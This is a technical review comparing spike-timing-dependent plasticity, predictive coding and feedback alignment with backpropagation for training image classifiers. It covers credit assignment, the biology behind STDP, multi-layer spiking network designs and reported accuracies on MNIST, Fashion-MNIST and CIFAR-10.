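# Spike-timing-dependent plasticity and predictive coding compared with backpropagation for image classification

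## What makes a learning rule local, and why look for one?

An artificial neural network classifies an image by passing its pixel values through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the layer below by numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. Training finds weights that make the last layer give the right label. The standard training algorithm, backpropagation, starts from the error at the output and computes how every weight in the network should change.

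Brains also have to adjust connections that lie many steps away from any visible mistake, and neuroscientists widely doubt that brains do this by backpropagation. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) and predictive coding are two alternatives. STDP changes a connection according to which of the two neurons it joins spikes first and how long the other takes to follow. In predictive coding, each layer predicts a neighbouring layer, and the network learns by reducing the prediction errors. Both are local learning rules, meaning each connection changes in response to signals available at that connection.

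### What one early weight depends on

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the correct answer. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The difficulty is working out how much each weight contributed to an error at the output, which is called credit assignment.

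A chain with one unit per layer is enough to show the problem. Leave out the non-linear functions, call the input x, and let the three layers compute h₁ = w₁x, h₂ = w₂h₁ and y = w₃h₂. If the target is t and the loss is ½(t − y)², the chain rule of calculus gives the change in the first weight:

Δw₁ = η · (t − y) · w₃ · w₂ · x

where η is a small step size. Of these quantities only x is present at the first connection. The error (t − y) arises at the far end of the network, and w₂ and w₃ belong to other connections.

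For example, with x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3, w₃ = 0.5 and t = 2, the output is 1.5 and the product after η is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 1.5, so w₁ should grow. If w₃ is −0.5 instead, the output is −1.5 and the product is 3.5 × (−0.5) × 3 × 2 = −10.5, so w₁ should shrink. The correct changes have opposite signs even though the values on either side of the first connection, x = 2 and h₁ = 1, are the same in both cases.

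Real networks have many units per layer, so the products become matrix products, and each step backwards also multiplies by the slope of the unit's non-linear function. In *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, Whittington and Bogacz describe how every unit receives an error term, which is the sum of the error terms in the layer above, weighted by the connections leading there. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the unit below it times the error term of the unit above it. The error term is the obstacle to locality because it depends on every layer further up, even though the final multiplication looks local.

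Most image networks also use convolution, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image and units at different positions share one set of weights. Sharing reduces the number of weights and helps the network generalise. It also adds a second non-local requirement, because many connections must hold the same value.

### Grades of locality

Locality restricts the information a learning rule can use to change a connection's weight. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for spiking networks, calls a rule spatially local if it uses only variables physically present at the connection, possibly modulated by a global signal. The weight must also be able to change without waiting for a network-wide operation, such as a complete backward pass; the survey calls such waiting update locking. Temporal locality, a separate requirement,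 excludes methods that store and replay the network's past activity.

The strictest local rules have two factors, the activity of the sending neuron and that of the receiving neuron. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write them as dw/dt = H(pre, post), where H is some function of the two neurons' states. The classic example is Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when both neurons are active together. STDP is a version of it that depends on precise spike timing. In its simplest form, Hebb's rule makes weights grow without limit. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, recount that with a forgetting term added, a linear unit learns the first principal component of its inputs, the direction in which they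 vary most. Such a rule can describe the data, but it has no term for whether a change was useful. In the chain above, it would change w₁ in the same way whether w₃ was positive or negative.

Three-factor rules add such a term: dw/dt = M × H(pre, post). M may stand for reward, surprise or error, and the neuromodulator dopamine may carry it in the brain. Because a reward usually arrives late, each connection keeps a fading record of recent coincidences, called an eligibility trace, for M to act on. A single broadcast M still leaves most of the credit assignment problem unsolved, because it marks an outcome as good or bad without separating the connections that caused it from those that happened to be active. Rules that correlate reward with random variation in activity can identify the connections responsible, but Frémaux and Gerstner note that they typically need thousands of trials. These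 rules also slow down as networks grow, because each neuron's effect on the result becomes harder to estimate.

Another approach gives each layer its own loss, for instance by attaching a small classifier to it. The gradient then crosses one layer instead of the whole network, but every layer needs the label. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (Perin, Anselmi and Deny, 2026) grades such losses by their degree of locality, which measures how far up the network a layer's loss can draw information from. In a three-layer network, degree 1 restricts each layer to its own inputs, weights and outputs, degree 2 adds the next layer up, and degree 3 includes every layer above, so the rule is no longer local.

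They tested degree 2 on a deliberately tiny task, classifying handwritten digits from only the middle row of pixels, with signs flipped at random so that no linear method could solve it. The discovered rule classified 67% of cases correctly and backpropagation 71%. Leaving the first layer at its random starting weights and training only the two layers above it gave 63%, so local learning in the first layer achieved about half the improvement that backpropagation did there. Fixing that layer to the principal components of the data, which an old two-factor rule can find, did slightly better than the discovered rule, at 68%. The discovered rule is local, but the search for it used backpropagation through whole training runs.

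Predictive coding is hard to place on any such scale, as is equilibrium propagation, which compares a network's settled states under small changes at its output. Their weight updates use only the activity of neighbouring units, but that activity carries error information across the whole network. Whittington and Bogacz illustrate this with the last layer of a network, where backpropagation changes a weight by (t − y) · h. Here t is the target, y is the output and h is the activity in the layer below. The change equals t · h − y · h, which is the Hebbian change with the target imposed on the output minus the same product without it. Feedback connections spread the target's effect to earlier layers, so the same subtraction there approximates backpropagation.

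With this arrangement, the network usually has to settle before its weights can change. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of learning methods, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) therefore rate predictive coding as only partly free of update locking. They rate equilibrium propagation as wholly free of it, although it also has to settle, which suggests that these labels depend heavily on judgement.

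### The biological objections

The best-known objection is that backpropagation sends errors backwards by multiplying them by the same weights that carried activity forwards, the factors w₂ and w₃ in the chain. A biological synapse transmits in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths, or some way of moving information about each synapse to where the calculation happens. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, reject one proposed solution, in which the information travels back along the nerve fibre, because such transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity. Two-way connections are more common in cortex than chance would predict, but they are not always present, and their strengths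 would still have to match.

Backpropagation also needs a separate backward pass. The network computes its output, stores the activities of every layer, and only then sends errors back through the layers. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues knew of no evidence that straightforwardly supports such distinct phases in the brain when they wrote *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018).

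Their more serious complaint is that backpropagation sends each neuron its own signed error through the network without influencing neural activity, and known biological feedback does not work that way. Rules that carry the error in neural activity have an advantage on this point, since their feedback does change what neurons do.

### Feedback alignment

Weight transport turned out to be the easiest of these objections to weaken. Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward copy of the weights with fixed random numbers and found that the network still learned. If e is the vector of output errors and W is the matrix of forward weights into the output layer, backpropagation sends Wᵀe to the layer below, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. Their method, feedback alignment, sends Be instead, where B is a fixed random matrix. This signal helps as long as eᵀWBe is positive on average,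 meaning that the signal points within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send.

There is no reason for it to do so at the start of training, and the measured angle is then about 90 degrees. The angle shrinks because the forward weights adapt to the feedback. In the chain, if a fixed positive number b replaces w₃ · w₂ and w₃ starts at −0.5, the first updates push w₁ the wrong way. But w₃ learns from its own local product, (t − y) · h₂, which is positive, so w₃ rises above zero, and from then on b has the right sign.

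On handwritten digits, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had an error rate of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation, averaged over 20 runs. This result is better treated as a tie than as a win for feedback alignment. In an earlier version of the work, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014) report that they chose the scale of the random weights by hand and stopped training with both methods when backpropagation began to overfit the test set.

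Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error directly to every hidden layer through separate random connections, instead of passing it back layer by layer. Both this method and the original feedback alignment still use a signed error carried on a separate pathway, and no hidden layer can learn until the network has produced its output. They solve the weight transport problem but are not strictly local.

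### The hardware motive

Engineers' interest in local rules is more practical than biological. Because backpropagation is non-local, it must store the results of the forward pass and cannot update layers in parallel, according to Innocenti (2025) in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*. Graphics processors handle these limits well, but neuromorphic chips, which place memory beside the computing elements and communicate through sparse events, do not. Al Mubasher and Awad report that chips such as Loihi and BrainScaleS-2 can learn on the device, but only with local plasticity rules. Developers therefore usually train large spiking networks on graphics processors and transfer the finished weights to the chip. A local rule that worked at scale would let a low-power device keep learning after deployment, regardless of how much energy it saved.

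### The datasets, and the trouble with MNIST

Claims about local rules rest largely on six collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Content | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test or validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clothing, greyscale | 28 × 28 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
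| CIFAR-100 | Objects and scenes, colour | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced ImageNet photographs, colour | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, colour | Varies, usually resized to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | About 1.28 million | 50,000 |

Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-5 error is the percentage for which the correct class is not among the five highest-scoring. Accuracy is 100% minus the error. On ImageNet, random guessing gives a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%.

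MNIST is a weak test because it hardly requires credit assignment. A linear classifier with no hidden layer gets roughly nine digits in ten right. Bartunov and colleagues point out that there is a prototypical 7, which a network can match like a template, but no prototypical bird. Classifying natural images takes several layers that build on one another, so a rule that trains its early layers badly can still score well on MNIST but will do poorly on natural images.

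Their own experiments show this most clearly. They compared backpropagation with feedback alignment and with target propagation, which sends each layer a desired activity through learned approximate inverses of the layers above. On MNIST, the variants of target propagation were only slightly worse than backpropagation, and feedback alignment did quite well. On ImageNet, in networks without shared weights, the top-1 errors were 71.4% for backpropagation, 93.1% for feedback alignment and 98.3% for the best version of target propagation, which is close to guessing. With convolution, backpropagation's error was 63.9%. All of these errors were high, even for 2018, and the team warned that more tuning might help the alternatives, though they were very far behind backpropagation.

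Later work closed the gap with backpropagation for feedback alignment by bringing the feedback weights into agreement with the forward weights. Al Mubasher and Awad cite Weight Mirror, which adjusts the feedback weights during training and reached 23.4% top-1 error on ImageNet, against 22.9% for backpropagation in the same 50-layer network. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* (2024) sends errors through two sets of feedback weights whose product comes to match the forward weights. Its better variant reached 69.3% top-1 accuracy in an 18-layer network, where backpropagation reached 69.7%. These methods scale because they closely approximate backpropagation's error signal, and they still send that signal down from the output. In late 2025, Innocenti still described training networks of more than ten layers on ImageNet-sized datasets as the main challenge for rules that rely only on interactions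 between neighbouring neurons.

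## How does spike-timing-dependent plasticity train a multi-layer network?

STDP meets the strictest definition of a local rule because it uses only the spike times of the two connected neurons and the connection's current strength. It therefore applies to spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief all-or-nothing events instead of continuous numbers.

### Spiking neurons

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron or a simplification of it. The neuron has one internal variable, its membrane potential V. Each arriving spike raises V by the weight of the connection it came through, and between spikes V leaks back towards a resting value:

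τₘ · dV/dt = −(V − V_rest)

where the time constant τₘ sets the speed of the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value. In many models the neuron then ignores its input for a short refractory period.

The leak makes the neuron sensitive to when its inputs arrive. Suppose τₘ is 20 ms, the resting value is 0, the threshold is 1.5 and two inputs each have a weight of 1. If their spikes arrive 10 ms apart, 0.61 of the first is left when the second arrives, so V reaches 1.61 and the neuron fires. If they arrive 60 ms apart, V reaches only 1.05 and the neuron does not fire.

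The threshold also makes spiking networks hard to train with backpropagation. In a simulation that runs in discrete time steps, a slight change to a weight usually leaves every spike unchanged but occasionally adds or removes one, so the gradient is zero or undefined. *Multi-Depth Temporal Fusion for Feedforward, Locally Trained Spiking Neural Networks* (Attar, Cicciarella and Rossi, 2026) describes a common remedy, which is to replace the threshold with a smooth function during training. STDP avoids this problem because it needs no gradient.

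### The recordings behind the rule

Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, measured the curve that many models copy. They cultured hippocampal neurons from embryonic rats and recorded from connected pairs. In each experiment, they stimulated the sending (presynaptic) neuron 60 times, once per second. If the connection was too weak to make the receiving (postsynaptic) neuron fire, they injected a pulse of current into that neuron to make it spike at a chosen time before or after the input. They measured the connection's strength again 20 to 30 minutes later.

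When the postsynaptic neuron spiked within 15 ms after the input, the 14 connections tested became 48% stronger on average. When it spiked 3 to 30 ms before the input, 12 connections became 18% weaker on average. Both effects faded as the interval grew and nearly disappeared beyond 20 ms. The switch from weakening to strengthening occurred within a window of about 5 ms around zero, where the results varied widely.

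Strengthening occurred mostly in initially weak connections, whereas the percentage by which connections weakened did not depend on their initial strength. Connections onto inhibitory neurons did not change, whichever neuron spiked first. Sjöström and Gerstner (2010), in *Spike-timing dependent plasticity*, list other exceptions, including synapses where the effect of spike order is reversed and synapses that weaken whatever the order. The rule used in image-classifying networks is therefore one idealised version of a biological process that varies between synapses.

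### The pair rule

Let Δt = t_post − t_pre, so that Δt is positive when the presynaptic spike comes first. The usual model of the curve is:

Δw = +A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the change shrinks as the interval between spikes grows. With A₊ = A₋ = 0.003 and τ₊ = τ₋ = 20 ms, if the presynaptic neuron spikes 10 ms before the postsynaptic one, the weight changes by 0.003 × exp(−0.5), or about +0.0018. If it spikes 5 ms after the postsynaptic one, the change is −0.003 × exp(−0.25), or about −0.0023. Sixty repetitions of the first pairing, one per second, would add about 0.11 to the weight.

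When the neurons spike several times, the model adds up the changes for all pairs of spikes. The connection can do this without storing the spike times, because each presynaptic spike leaves a trace that decays with time constant τ₊. When the postsynaptic neuron spikes, the weight grows in proportion to the remaining trace. Postsynaptic spikes also leave a trace, which determines how much the next presynaptic spike weakens the connection. Sjöström and Gerstner suggest that the presynaptic trace could be neurotransmitter still bound to receptors, and the postsynaptic trace could be the voltage or calcium that a spike leaves behind as it travels back into the dendrites. Both would be physically present at the synapse, so the rule is local in time as well as in space.

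The pair rule fails when neurons fire quickly. At more than about 25 pairings per second, each presynaptic spike also comes soon after the previous postsynaptic one, so the rule predicts less strengthening, whereas experiments find more. A rule based on triplets of two postsynaptic spikes and one presynaptic spike fits those data better. The image networks described below avoid this problem because each neuron spikes at most once per image.

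### Why the weights need limits

An input that helps to make a neuron fire necessarily arrives just before the neuron's spike. The rule strengthens it, which makes it more likely to trigger the next spike, and so on. For inputs with random timing, Sjöström and Gerstner give the average change as

Δw ∝ α · f_post · f_pre + β · f_pre

where f_pre and f_post are the two firing rates. The coefficient α is the net area under the STDP curve, A₊τ₊ − A₋τ₋. The coefficient β is positive and reflects the postsynaptic spikes that the input itself helps to cause. In the worked example the two halves of the curve cancel, so α is zero, only the positive term is left, and every active connection grows indefinitely.

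If the weakening half is larger, α is negative and average growth stops once f_post reaches β/|α|. This stabilises the neuron's firing rate without any further mechanism, but individual weights can still drift apart until they reach the model's weight limits.

Hard bounds apply the rule unchanged until a weight reaches its minimum or maximum. Soft bounds make strengthening proportional to w_max − w and weakening proportional to w, so each change shrinks as the weight nears the limit it is moving towards. Soft bounds are closer to Bi and Poo's data, in which strong connections did not strengthen and weakening was a roughly constant percentage of initial strength. The model in *Sub-Optimality of the Early Visual System Explained Through Biologically Plausible Plasticity* raises both factors to adjustable powers, where 1 gives soft bounds and 0 removes the dependence on the weight.

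Another option is normalisation, which rescales a neuron's weights together, for instance to keep their sum constant. This makes learning less local, because each connection's change then depends on all the neuron's other connections.

### Turning an image into spikes

Masquelier and Thorpe (2007), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*, applied STDP to photographs in a convolutional network with one trained layer. Kheradpisheh, Ganjtabesh and colleagues (2016), in *STDP-based spiking deep convolutional neural networks for object recognition*, extended the design to three trained layers.

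The deeper network begins with a contrast filter that subtracts a broad blur of the image from a narrow one. In the network for faces and motorbikes, the filter covers 7 × 7 pixels, and the two blurs have standard deviations of 1 and 2 pixels. Much like the ganglion cells of the retina, the filter responds strongly to spots and edges and hardly at all to uniform areas. ON cells respond where the centre is brighter than its surroundings, and OFF cells where it is darker. Masquelier and Thorpe started one stage later, with ready-made filters for edges at four orientations, because earlier work had shown that STDP could produce such filters from retina-like input.

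The network then converts the strength of each response into the time of a single spike, which is called latency coding or time-to-first-spike coding. A filter response r produces a spike at time t = 1/r, so responses of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 produce spikes at times 2, 4 and 10 in arbitrary units. Responses below a threshold produce no spike.

Any formula that gives stronger responses earlier spikes would work, because the learning rule in these networks depends only on the order of the spikes. The code is also robust to changes in lighting, because doubling the contrast of an image halves all the latencies but leaves their order the same.

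### Learning within one layer

A convolutional layer consists of several maps. The neurons in each map share weights, so they detect the same feature at different positions. They integrate and fire without a leak: each neuron adds up the weights of the inputs that have spiked so far and fires when the sum reaches its threshold. In the brain, the leak helps separate one wave of spikes from the next. These networks do not need the leak because they process one image at a time and reset all potentials to zero before the next.

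The learning rule is a simplified form of STDP:

Δw = +a₊ · w(1 − w) if the input spiked before the neuron or at the same time

Δw = −a₋ · w(1 − w) if the input spiked later or not at all

Masquelier and Thorpe drop the exponentials from the pair rule, assuming that the whole wave of spikes lasts only 20 to 30 ms and so every interval is short. The approximation is loose, since with a time constant of 20 ms the pair rule's effect would fall by almost two-thirds over 20 ms. Their rule also counts silent inputs as late, even though these inputs have no spikes to pair. This removes the random initial weights on inputs that never contribute.

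Kheradpisheh and colleagues set a₊ to 0.004 and a₋ to 0.003, with initial weights close to 0.8. Each update is scaled by w(1 − w), so at a weight of 0.8 it adds 0.00064 or subtracts 0.00048. The steps are largest at a weight of 0.5 and almost vanish near 0 and 1. Unlike soft bounds, this factor slows both strengthening and weakening at both ends, so weights that get near either limit tend to stay there. A fully learned feature therefore uses some inputs at close to full weight and nearly ignores the rest.

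If the rate a₋ is larger than a₊, the weights can decay until the neurons stop firing. If a₊ is much larger than a₋, a neuron tends to learn several patterns and respond to all of them.

### Competition between neurons

The networks use winner-take-all competition because many neurons would learn the same thing if every neuron that fired also learned. Within each map, the first neuron to reach its threshold wins, updates its weights and shares them with every other neuron in the map. If several neurons fire in the same time step, the one with the highest potential wins.

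Inhibition between maps makes them learn different features. When a neuron fires, it silences the neurons at the same position in the other maps until the next image. During learning, a winner also stops neurons within a small neighbourhood around it in the other maps from updating their weights. A map that loses at one place can still win on a different pattern elsewhere in the image.

In *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, Diehl and Cook (2015) combined inhibition between neurons with adaptive thresholds. A neuron's threshold rises when it fires often, which gives other neurons a chance to fire. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning With Winner-Takes-All Based STDP*, Ferré, Mamalet and Thorpe (2018) used winner-take-all competition to select which image patches to learn from, and normalised each feature to keep training stable.

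### Pooling and adding layers

A pooling layer follows each convolutional layer. Each pooling neuron receives input from a small window of one map and fires as soon as any neuron in that window does. Because stronger responces come earlier, passing on the first spike is equivalent to taking the maximum response. The next layer then receives nearly the same input when a feature moves by a few pixels. Pooling also reduces the number of neurons, and its connection weights are fixed.

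STDP trains the network one layer at a time. Kheradpisheh and colleagues train the first convolutional layer until almost all its weights are near 0 or 1. They check this by averaging w(1 − w) over the layer's weights, and stop when the average has fallen from about 0.16 to below 0.01. They then fix these weights and train the second layer on the first layer's spikes, and so on. Each layer therefore learns from stable inputs and combines the features of the layer below, so the features progress from edges to parts of objects to whole faces or motorbikes.

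The higher layers take longer to train. Their features are rarer, so their neurons reach threshold less often. Their receptive fields are also larger, so each winner blocks learning over a wider area and fewer maps update on each image.

The STDP update is local and no error travels down through the network, but other parts of the procedure are not local. Copying the winner's weights across a map is the weight sharing common to convolutional networks, and Masquelier and Thorpe doubted that the brain could do this. They pointed to an alternative suggested by the neuroscientist Peter Földiák, in which neurons at different positions learn separately and those with similar preferences later connect to the same pooling neuron. Choosing one winner from an entire map also requires a signal that spans the map, and moving from layer to layer requires something outside the network to determine when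 a layer has finished learning.

### What the rule picks out

The simplified rule makes it possible to work out which inputs a neuron will keep. Let p be the fraction of a neuron's learning events in which a given input has spiked by the time the neuron fires. The average change in that input's weight is

w(1 − w) · [a₊ · p − a₋ · (1 − p)]

which is positive when p is greater than a₋/(a₊ + a₋). With rates of 0.004 and 0.003, the cut-off is 3/7, or about 43%. Masquelier and Thorpe used different rates in the same ratio, so their cut-off is the same. An input survives if it is early in more than about 43% of the images from which the neuron learns.

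STDP concentrates weight on patterns that are both high in contrast and common, because high contrast produces early spikes and a common pattern produces them repeatedly. The network usually doesn't learn backgrounds because they differ too much from one photograph to the next.

Learning also makes the neuron respond sooner. In Masquelier and Thorpe's network, each neuron in the trained layer has 1,024 connections and a threshold of 64. With initial weights of about 0.8, it needs roughly 80 input spikes to fire. Once the weights of a pattern's earliest inputs are close to 1, the first 64 spikes are enough. Inputs that used to arrive just before the neuron's spike now arrive after it, so their weights decrease. *Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity Finds the Start of Repeating Patterns* (Masquelier, Guyonneau and Thorpe, 2008) reports the same tendency when inputs fired continuously and the repeating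 pattern was hidden among equally dense random activity.

Precise spike timing may matter less for still images than this account suggests. As a control, Masquelier and Thorpe replaced spike times with firing rates and STDP with a version of Hebb's rule. The network still learned recognisable parts of faces and motorbikes, and classification was only slightly worse. Ferré and colleagues showed that, for inputs that do not change over time, neurons using the order of spikes are equivalent to rectified linear units, a common type of non-spiking unit that outputs zero for negative input. Spike timing more clearly improves speed, since a neuron can respond before all its input has arrived.

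The formula for the average weight change does not include class labels, so swapping the labels in the training set would not affect how the weights develop. An input can therefore lose its weight even if it is ideal for telling classes apart. Suppose a neuron fires for all ten digits and one input is early only for the digit 7. If the digits are equally common, p is about 10%, far below the cut-off, and the weight falls towards zero. Inputs from strokes that many digits share are more likely to keep their weights.

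Mozafari, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2017), in *First-spike based visual categorization using reward-modulated STDP*, demonstrated this weakness with a small task. Two artificial patterns produced spikes at the same positions and had the same early spikes, but their later spikes came in a different order. With small receptive fields and low thresholds, STDP learned the shared early part and never separated the patterns, because nothing in the rule favors the spikes that distinguish them. It succeeded in 80% of runs after the researchers enlarged the receptive fields to cover the whole pattern and raised the threshold so that neurons fired only after receiving later spikes.

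Class-specific features can still arise when the classes look very different. Masquelier and Thorpe trained 20 neurons on a mixture of face, motorbike and background images, and some neurons came to prefer faces and others motorbikes. Once a neuron slightly prefers faces, it stops firing for motorbikes, so p depends only on the faces. In their first experiments, they had trained separate sets of neurons on faces alone and on motorbikes alone. The learning rule used no labels in those experiments, but the choice of training images supplied the same information.

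### Adding labels with a separate readout

The simplest way to use labels is to train the features without them and then train a readout, a classifier that predicts the class from the features. Kheradpisheh and colleagues stop the neurons in the last convolutional layer from firing and record each map's highest potential after all the input spikes have arrived. This potential measures how closely the best-matching part of the image resembles the map's feature. They then use these values to train a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes.

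The features in this scheme still come from STDP alone, but the support vector machine is not local, because it fits its weights to the whole training set at once. It is used mostly for convenience. Illing, Gerstner and Brea (2019) point out in *Biologically plausible deep learning* that a single readout layer can learn with the delta rule, Δw = η(t − y)h, which is the same change that backpropagation makes in a last layer. The error (t − y) arises at the neuron whose connections are changing, so no signal has to cross another layer. They also trained a readout of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with STDP.

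With either kind of readout, the labels do not affect the features. If STDP has discarded an input that distinguishes two classes, the readout cannot recover it. Supervised fine-tuning can recover it by starting from the weights STDP learned and adjusting the features with gradients. *Training Deep Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks With STDP-Based Unsupervised Pre-training* uses this approach, but the learning is then no longer local.

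### Reward-modulated STDP

Reward-modulated STDP (R-STDP) uses the label to set the direction of the weight change. It is a three-factor rule whose third factor is reward or punishment. Mozafari and colleagues assign each map in the trained layer to a class, and the class of the first neuron to spike is the network's answer. That neuron is also the only one to compute a weight change, which its map then shares. The direction of the change depends on whether the answer was right:

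| When the input spiked | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the winning neuron, or at the same time | Strengthen | Weaken |
| After the winning neuron, or not at all | Weaken | Strengthen |

The network applies ordinary STDP after a correct answer and reverses it after a wrong one. The reversal makes the neuron that fired less responsive to the pattern that triggered it and more responsive to other inputs. If no neuron fires, the weights don't change. The size of each weight change again includes the factor w(1 − w).

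In the task with the two artificial patterns, R-STDP separated them in 98 of 100 runs, using the small receptive fields and low thresholds with which STDP had failed. It also unlearned the original assignment when the researchers swapped the two target patterns after 200 rounds of training. The network received mostly punishments for about 80 rounds and then settled on the new assignment. Ordinary STDP could not have adapted, because the images had not changed.

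A reward broadcast to the whole network normally does not identify which connections were responsible for it. Mozafari and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because the first spike alone decides the answer, so the neuron that learns is always the one that produced the answer. This does not hold in earlier layers, where many neurons contribute to each answer.

This may explain why deeper networks tend to use R-STDP only near the output. In the network of Attar and colleagues, ordinary STDP trains four convolutional layers, and R-STDP trains only the readout, which has several neurons for each class. Because labels don't affect the layers before the readout, no later signal could restore information that an intermediate layer had lost, so the researchers added fixed pathways that carry early spikes around the deeper layers.

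R-STDP updates are local under the definition that allows one broadcast signal, but part of the training procedure is not. To prevent overfitting, Mozafari and colleagues multiply rewarded changes by the fraction of training images that the network got wrong in the last round, and punished changes by the fraction it got right. At 90% correct, for example, rewards are nine times as common as punishments but have one-ninth of the weight. These fractions depend on counts over the entire training set, which no single connection could collect.

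### Supervised STDP with target spike times

Labels can also specify when an output neuron should fire. For an image of a 7, the neuron for class 7 might have an early target time, while the others should fire late or stay silent. ReSuMe, which Caviglia and colleagues list among the early supervised methods for spiking networks, compares the target spike with the actual one. Apart from a constant term, its update rule strengthens recently active inputs at the target time and weakens recently active inputs at the time of the actual spike.

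Suppose the target is 15 ms and the neuron actually fires at 25 ms, with the same constants as the earlier example. The weight of an input that spiked at 10 ms increases by 0.003 × exp(−5/20) at the target time and decreases by 0.003 × exp(−15/20) at the actual spike, a net change of about +0.0009. An input that spiked at 20 ms was too late for the target, so its weight only decreases, by about 0.0023. The neuron comes to depend on inputs that arrive before the target time. Once it fires at the target time, the two changes cancel and learning stops. The subtraction has the same form as the delta rule, with spikes in place of continuous activities.

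A teaching input can also impose the desired response on a neuron directly, and STDP then adjusts its synapses. In *Supervised Learning with Complex Spikes and Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, Houghton (2014) proposes that the cerebellum may work this way. Its Purkinje cells receive a powerful input from climbing fibres, which triggers a burst followed by a sustained rise in the cell's potential. In a simple simulation, this rise combined with STDP was enough for the climbing fibre to supervise learning. The simulation models a single cell type and provides little evidence about image classification.

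These updates are local at the output as long as each output neuron receives its own target signal, whereas R-STDP needs only one signal for the whole network. Hidden neurons have no target times, because a label doesn't specify when an edge detector should fire. Working out useful times for them from the output target requires finding how each hidden spike affected the output, which is the credit assignment problem again. Illing and colleagues avoided this problem in their spiking networks by fixing the hidden layer's weights at random values and using STDP only for the readout.

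## How accurate are image classifiers trained with spike-timing-dependent plasticity?

Networks that learn their features by STDP correctly classify about 95 to 98% of the digits in MNIST, 86% of the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST and 62% of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Spiking networks that learn by backpropagation reach about 96% on CIFAR-10. It is hard to tell how much of the STDP networks' accuracy comes from STDP, because all of them use labels somewhere, usually in a readout, and a readout can classify surprisingly well from untrained features.

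### Which weights STDP trains

Diehl and Cook's 2015 network, still the usual reference point, reached 95% accuracy on MNIST with a single layer of STDP-trained neurons. Diehl and Cook used labels only after training, to assign each neuron to the digit it responded to most. Kheradpisheh and colleagues reached 98.4% with convolutional layers and a support vector machine as the readout. On two collections of object images, Caltech 101 and ETH-80, they reported that STDP features did better than those of an autoencoder, a network that learns by reproducing its input. Illing and colleagues list several other STDP networks from the same years, with MNIST accuracies between 93% and 98%.

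Falez (2019), in a doctoral thesis, then studied STDP on three sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, and compared several ways of filtering colour images into ON and OFF signals. Caviglia and colleagues overlook this work when they credit a later, adaptive version of STDP with bringing unsupervised plasticity to CIFAR-10 for the first time.

*Attention via Synaptic Plasticity is All You Need* (Mondal and Kumar, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy of 94.35% on CIFAR-10, and 78.08% on CIFAR-100, for a spiking transformer called S2TDPT. A transformer splits the image into patches and calculates how strongly each patch should draw on every other patch. It normally gets these attention scores by comparing two vectors, a query from one patch and a key from the other. S2TDPT instead counts the spikes in each vector and converts the counts into spike times, with more spikes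 giving an earlier time. It then puts the difference between the two times into the STDP formula and adds a constant to get the attention score.

The network uses this formula only to process images, and backpropagation trains the weights, including those that produce the queries and keys. The formula does not seem to improve accuracy. Spikingformer, the design that Mondal and Kumar modified, has the same number of parameters but uses conventional attention, and its accuracy is 95.61% and 79.09%. One possible reason is that the formula's attention score depends only on the two spike counts, so it ignores which features the patches share.

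Other methods can also be mistaken for STDP because of their names. Spike-timing-dependent backpropagation, which reached 92.22% on CIFAR-10, is a gradient method. S-TLLR keeps STDP-like traces at each connection, but it also sends errors back through the layers at every time step.

| Network | Dataset | Layers before the readout | Weights STDP trained | Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
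| Diehl and Cook | MNIST | 1 | The feature layer | Neurons assigned to digits after training | 95% |
| Kheradpisheh and colleagues | MNIST | Up to 3, convolutional | The feature layers | Support vector machine | 98.4% |
| Illing and colleagues, random weights | MNIST | 1, fixed | The readout only | Supervised STDP | 98.2% |
| Illing and colleagues, random edge filters | MNIST | 1, fixed | The readout only | Supervised STDP | 98.6% |
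| Attar and colleagues | MNIST | 4, convolutional | The feature layers | R-STDP | 96.6% |
| Attar and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 4, convolutional | The feature layers | R-STDP | 86.3% |
| Attar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4, convolutional | The feature layers | R-STDP | 62.5% |
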